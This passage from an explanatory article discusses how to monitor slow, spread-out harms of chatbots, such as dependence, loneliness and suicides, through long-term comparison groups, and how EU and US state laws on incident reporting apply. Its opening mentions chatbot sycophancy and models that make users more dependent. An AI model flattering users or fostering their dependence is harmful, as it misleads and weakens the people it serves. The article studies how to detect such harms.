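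Participants said that some measurements require longer observation and more record-keeping. They considered the effects of AI systems on their users understudied, and asked how to monitor sycophancy and record changes in users' behaviour. Rao and colleagues also cite research questioning whether incident databases can capture a harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them. If everyone became slightly less satisfied with their friends, for example, no single user would have an incident to report.

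Asking users for feedback has its own bias. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Such surveys might reveal that a model gives bad answers, but someone who has happily come to depend on a chatbot would have no complaint to report.

Participants also described struggling to adapt their monitoring to rapid releases. One said that an organization can take months to approve a study of people, even one exempt from full ethical review. Google might have added Gemini 4 Argon to the Gemini app and removed it in that time. Companies also have little incentive to monitor, since monitoring costs money and they may have to disclose what they find.

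Some of these problems have a fairly simple technical solution. A developer could keep a small random group of users on the old model for a year and compare them with people who received the new one. For ChatGPT, 0.1% of users would be enough to detect a doubling of rare crises. Sigerson and colleagues recommend this kind of long experiment to platforms, and the developer would not need to recruit new participants.

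The comparison would require keeping old models running, which is expensive, and withholding improvements from some users. The developer would also have to measure something other than activity, perhaps with short questionnaires about loneliness and dependence. People who left would drop out of the data, as patients who change insurer drop out of the FDA's monitoring system, so the developer would have to contact them elsewhere. Following one person's conversations for a year also raises greater privacy concerns than checking a sample of separate replies. Finally, the comparison would reveal only differences between the two models, so it would miss any loneliness that both caused equally.

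### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess those risks, test their models against attack, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to consequences such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives a company 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to physical or mental health.

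A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could therefore qualify, even though the harm built up slowly. But the reporting deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so no report is due if nobody has made the connection. Small effects on many people would not count as serious harm to any of them.

The code also commits developers to monitor their models after release, which could in principle cover slower effects. But it focuses on systemic risks, and the four that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest of these to the harms that chatbot trials have looked for, but it concerns attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that makes ordinary users a little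 more dependent on it.

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, is narrower. It requires large developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they release a new frontier model, as AI Futures Notes explains. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from the start of 2027. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot's contribution to 60 separate suicides over a year would probably not meet that definition, even though the total is more than 50.

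California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, comes closer to covering slow harms. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Since January 2026, their operators have needed a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, a measure some OpenAI researchers had earlier proposed for ChatGPT.

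From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This regular monitoring does not depend on anyone noticing an unusual event. But the number could rise because more users were in distress, because the chatbot had become better at recognizing distress, or because more people were using it. To distinguish these causes, the state would need to know how many people used each chatbot, how often the operator's checks missed someone in distress, and how users were doing some months later.
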